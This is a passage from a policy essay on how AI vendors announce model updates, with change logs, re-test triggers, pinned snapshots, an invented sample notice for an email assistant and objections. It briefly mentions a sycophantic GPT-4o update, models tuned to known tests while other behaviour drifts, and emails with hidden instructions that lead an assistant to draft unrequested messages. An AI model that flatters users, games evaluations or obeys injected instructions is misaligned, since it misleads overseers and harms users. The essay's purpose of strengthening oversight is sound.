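That falls short of full separation, since unused code can still have flaws and the feature's files may still take up space. Chrome's 4 GB model is large enough to justify a separate download that users can accept or refuse. A vendor could also label a feature a security improvement to install it despite a user's refusal. If a model has several uses, such as detecting scams and answering websites' requests, separate switches would let people keep scam detection and turn off the other uses.

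For hosted models, the equivalent of a security patch is an urgent change to a filter. The vendor should apply it to every version immediately, including pinned ones, and record the change.

### Change logs that operators can use

Eight of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall scored keep a public change log, but only two flag changes relevant to safety, and only two provide a log that software can read. The logs cover new models and prices better than changes in how existing models behave.

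Some vendors record even small changes. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI logged an update that used the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Users could learn from the entry why their answers sounded different, but it included no measurements. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to list known limitations when it announced updates. An operator would also want to know whether the new tone made the model more likely to agree with false statements.

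A useful entry would list what the system could do before and after the change, the versions affected, the test results and anything important the vendor didn't test. A standard format would also help. Microsoft's *Message center post structure updates may require admin script changes* (2026) announced standard headings for its notices, such as "Rollout Schedule", partly so that customers' software could process them.

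Testing every update takes time, and a vendor will be tempted to publish the results that look best. Honest results can also mislead. OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o looked good, so an entry listing them would have reassured people about a faulty model.

### Deciding in advance when to test again

Vendors could also state beforehand which changes will lead to new safety tests, a gap that *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* identified. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

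- **Capability:** a vendor repeats its full safety evaluation if a model's benchmark scores or refusals change by more than a set amount, or if a new dangerous capability appears.
- **Drift:** a vendor updates its documentation if the answers to a large set of prompts have changed measurably.
- **Component:** a vendor logs any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, routing or tools within a fixed period.

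The component trigger is the most practical because it doesn't depend on a test detecting anything. It would have covered the system-prompt change and, if the vendor counted the way it stores conversations as a component, the faulty deletion of reasoning in Claude Code. But it is too weak for new powers, because access to a new tool would require only a log entry. The email assistant could start sending emails before anyone at the operator had agreed.

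Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations. They also warn that vendors could tune their models to a known test while other behaviour changed. Rotating the tests, or giving qualified outsiders private ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

They also want legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, since vendors' terms can hinder such testing. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

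Operators can set their own triggers. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest that an operator write down what its product must do, group tests by the harm a failure would cause, and block any update that fails a group. For example, a coding assistant might need to pass more than 95% of its database tests and have no security violations. Separate groups prevent a gain in one area from hiding a failure in another.

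Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Authentication and database code stayed fairly stable, while tasks that required structured output varied more. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. They suspect a silent change to the servers, but with so few runs the difference could easily have been chance.

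Any strict gate can block a model that meets its standard by chance. If an operator requires at least 19 of 20 tests to pass, the gate will still block a new model with a true pass rate of 97% about 12% of the time. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh examples as well as a fixed set, because a fixed set alone shows only how well the model handles familiar questions.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further and proposes suspending an agent whenever the vendor releases a new version of the underlying model. The proposed monitoring system compares the agent's reasoning with a baseline recorded during testing. A new model may reason differently, so comparing it with the old baseline can cause false alarms or, worse, false reassurance. The agent returns to work only after it passes a new round of tests.

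This suits the problem of a better model with an old permission, but suspension takes the agent out of service during testing. If the vendor changes the model every 30 days and testing takes five, the agent is unavailable a sixth of the time. A pinned snapshot lets the operator test the new version while the old one keeps working. Chishti and colleagues' gate also needs a pinned snapshot to block a new version, because otherwise the operator's staff are already using that version when the tests begin.

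### A sample notice

The vendor of the email assistant could announce the sending feature like this. All the details are invented.

| Item | Notice sent to administrators on March 1, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Old powers | Read and search the user's mailbox; write drafts |
| New powers | Send, reply to and forward emails, including attachments |
| Data reached | The assistant can read nothing new, but it can now send anything in the mailbox to people outside your organisation |
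| Approval | The user must approve each email. We will send a separate notice before offering any way to skip this step |
| Default | Off for everyone |
| Effective date | Administrators can turn sending on from April 5, 2027 |
| What else changes | New system prompt; the model remains the snapshot of January 12, 2027 |
| Tests run | We tried 600 emails containing hidden instructions. In 9 cases (1.5%), the assistant prepared an email that the user had not requested |
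| Not tested | Shared mailboxes; languages other than English |
| How to refuse | Do nothing, and sending stays off. Choose "Never" to refuse it in future versions too. Drafting and security fixes continue either way |

An administrator can use the test results to estimate the risk. If the company receives 200 such emails a year, the assistant will prepare about three unwanted messages. Early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about one in six dangerous commands. If the company's staff do no better, they will probably approve two or three of those messages. The comparison is rough, since emails aren't shell commands, but it suggests the administrator should also limit who can receive emails from the assistant.

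### What the norms would have changed in four cases

The table shows what operators or users would have learned in four earlier cases if the vendor had followed each norm.

| Norm | GitHub's model policy | Chrome's model download | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT router rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Served-version identifier | Little, as models have visible names | Websites could see which model version answered | Users could tell the old, new and restored versions apart | Users could see which model answered |
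| Supported snapshots | Little | Websites could keep a version they had tested | Users could compare the two versions | Little |
| Direct notice with time to refuse | Administrators would hear about each later model | Users would know before the download | Users would know about the update, but not its flaw | Free users would know they were losing automatic reasoning |
| New powers off until accepted | Administrators would see each model before staff got it | Users would have to agree to the model | Nothing, as it added no powers | Nothing, as it removed a capability |
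| Explicit choices preserved | Already done for named models | Users who deleted the model would know it was gone for good | Nothing | Little, as most had made no choice |
| Separate security fixes | Nothing | Users would know they could refuse the model and still get patches | Nothing | Nothing |
| Log with capabilities and tests | How each new model differs from approved ones | What the model does and which features use it | Mostly reassuring results | How much accuracy free users might lose |
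| Triggers for re-evaluation | When a model needs a new review | When websites should repeat their tests | The flaw, if the tests measured flattery | That routing had changed, which OpenAI did log |

Direct notice would have given people new information in all four cases. It would have made the most difference to Chrome's users, who could then have decided whether they wanted the model before it arrived. It would have helped least with GPT-4o, because OpenAI didn't know what was wrong. Users might have connected the flattery with the update sooner, but OpenAI could have warned them only if it had run a suitable test.

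People who use Chrome at home or ChatGPT for free have no administrator. A norm that relies on administrators would leave them out, so the vendor has to ask these users directly.

### Objections and replies

Old versions may be less safe. GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot was much easier to jailbreak than the June one, and Anthropic describes its newer models as safer. Operators that stay on an old version may also expose other people to harm. Vendors should therefore be free to end support early for a stated safety reason. But they shouldn't assume that a newer version is safer, since OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's sycophancy by restoring the previous version.

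Announcing an update can also help attackers, particularly if the announcement describes a weakness before everyone has the fix. Vendors can apply urgent fixes first and explain them later. Announcing a new capability carries less risk because attackers can discover it by using the product. Vendors can also publish test results without the test prompts.

Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with their number. A vendor that releases a model every two months has to serve six at once if it supports each for a year, and twelve if it supports each for two. Vendors could charge for longer support or restrict access to old models. Anthropic has done the latter with Claude Opus 3, which remains available after retirement to paying users of its app and, on request, through the API. Most operators need an old model to stay available long enough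 to test its replacement, but not forever.

Vendors also need to test changes on people who don't know which version they have. They can still tell users that they may receive an experimental model, just as participants in a medical trial know that they may receive a placebo. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase to its testing. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic than typical users, so some broader blind tests will still be useful. Vendors should limit those to changes in behaviour, excluding new capabilities such as sending emails, and tell users about them afterwards.

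The most serious practical objection is that more notices cause more fatigue. ChangePilot quotes Michael Blumenthal, who has followed changes to Microsoft 365 for eight years: "You can't even read all of them anymore." Sorting changes by what they add could reduce how many notices administrators have to read. Suppose 5% of 2,500 notices a year concern new data, new actions or reduced approval requirements. At ten minutes each, reading those 125 would take about 21 hours a year, compared with 417 for all 2,500. The rest could go in a log that people search when something seems wrong. Barber describes a Microsoft service that lets customers' AI tools search the company's release information. This could help, though the tools may miss something important.

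The 5% is a guess, and the share will probably rise as vendors build more agents. At 30%, administrators would get three notices every working day, which is too many for a small company. Vendors would also be tempted to label expansions as changes in behaviour. The default matters most for administrators who can't keep up with the notices. If new powers stay off until someone accepts them, an administrator who overlooks a notice won't get the new feature, but the assistant won't start sending emails without approval.
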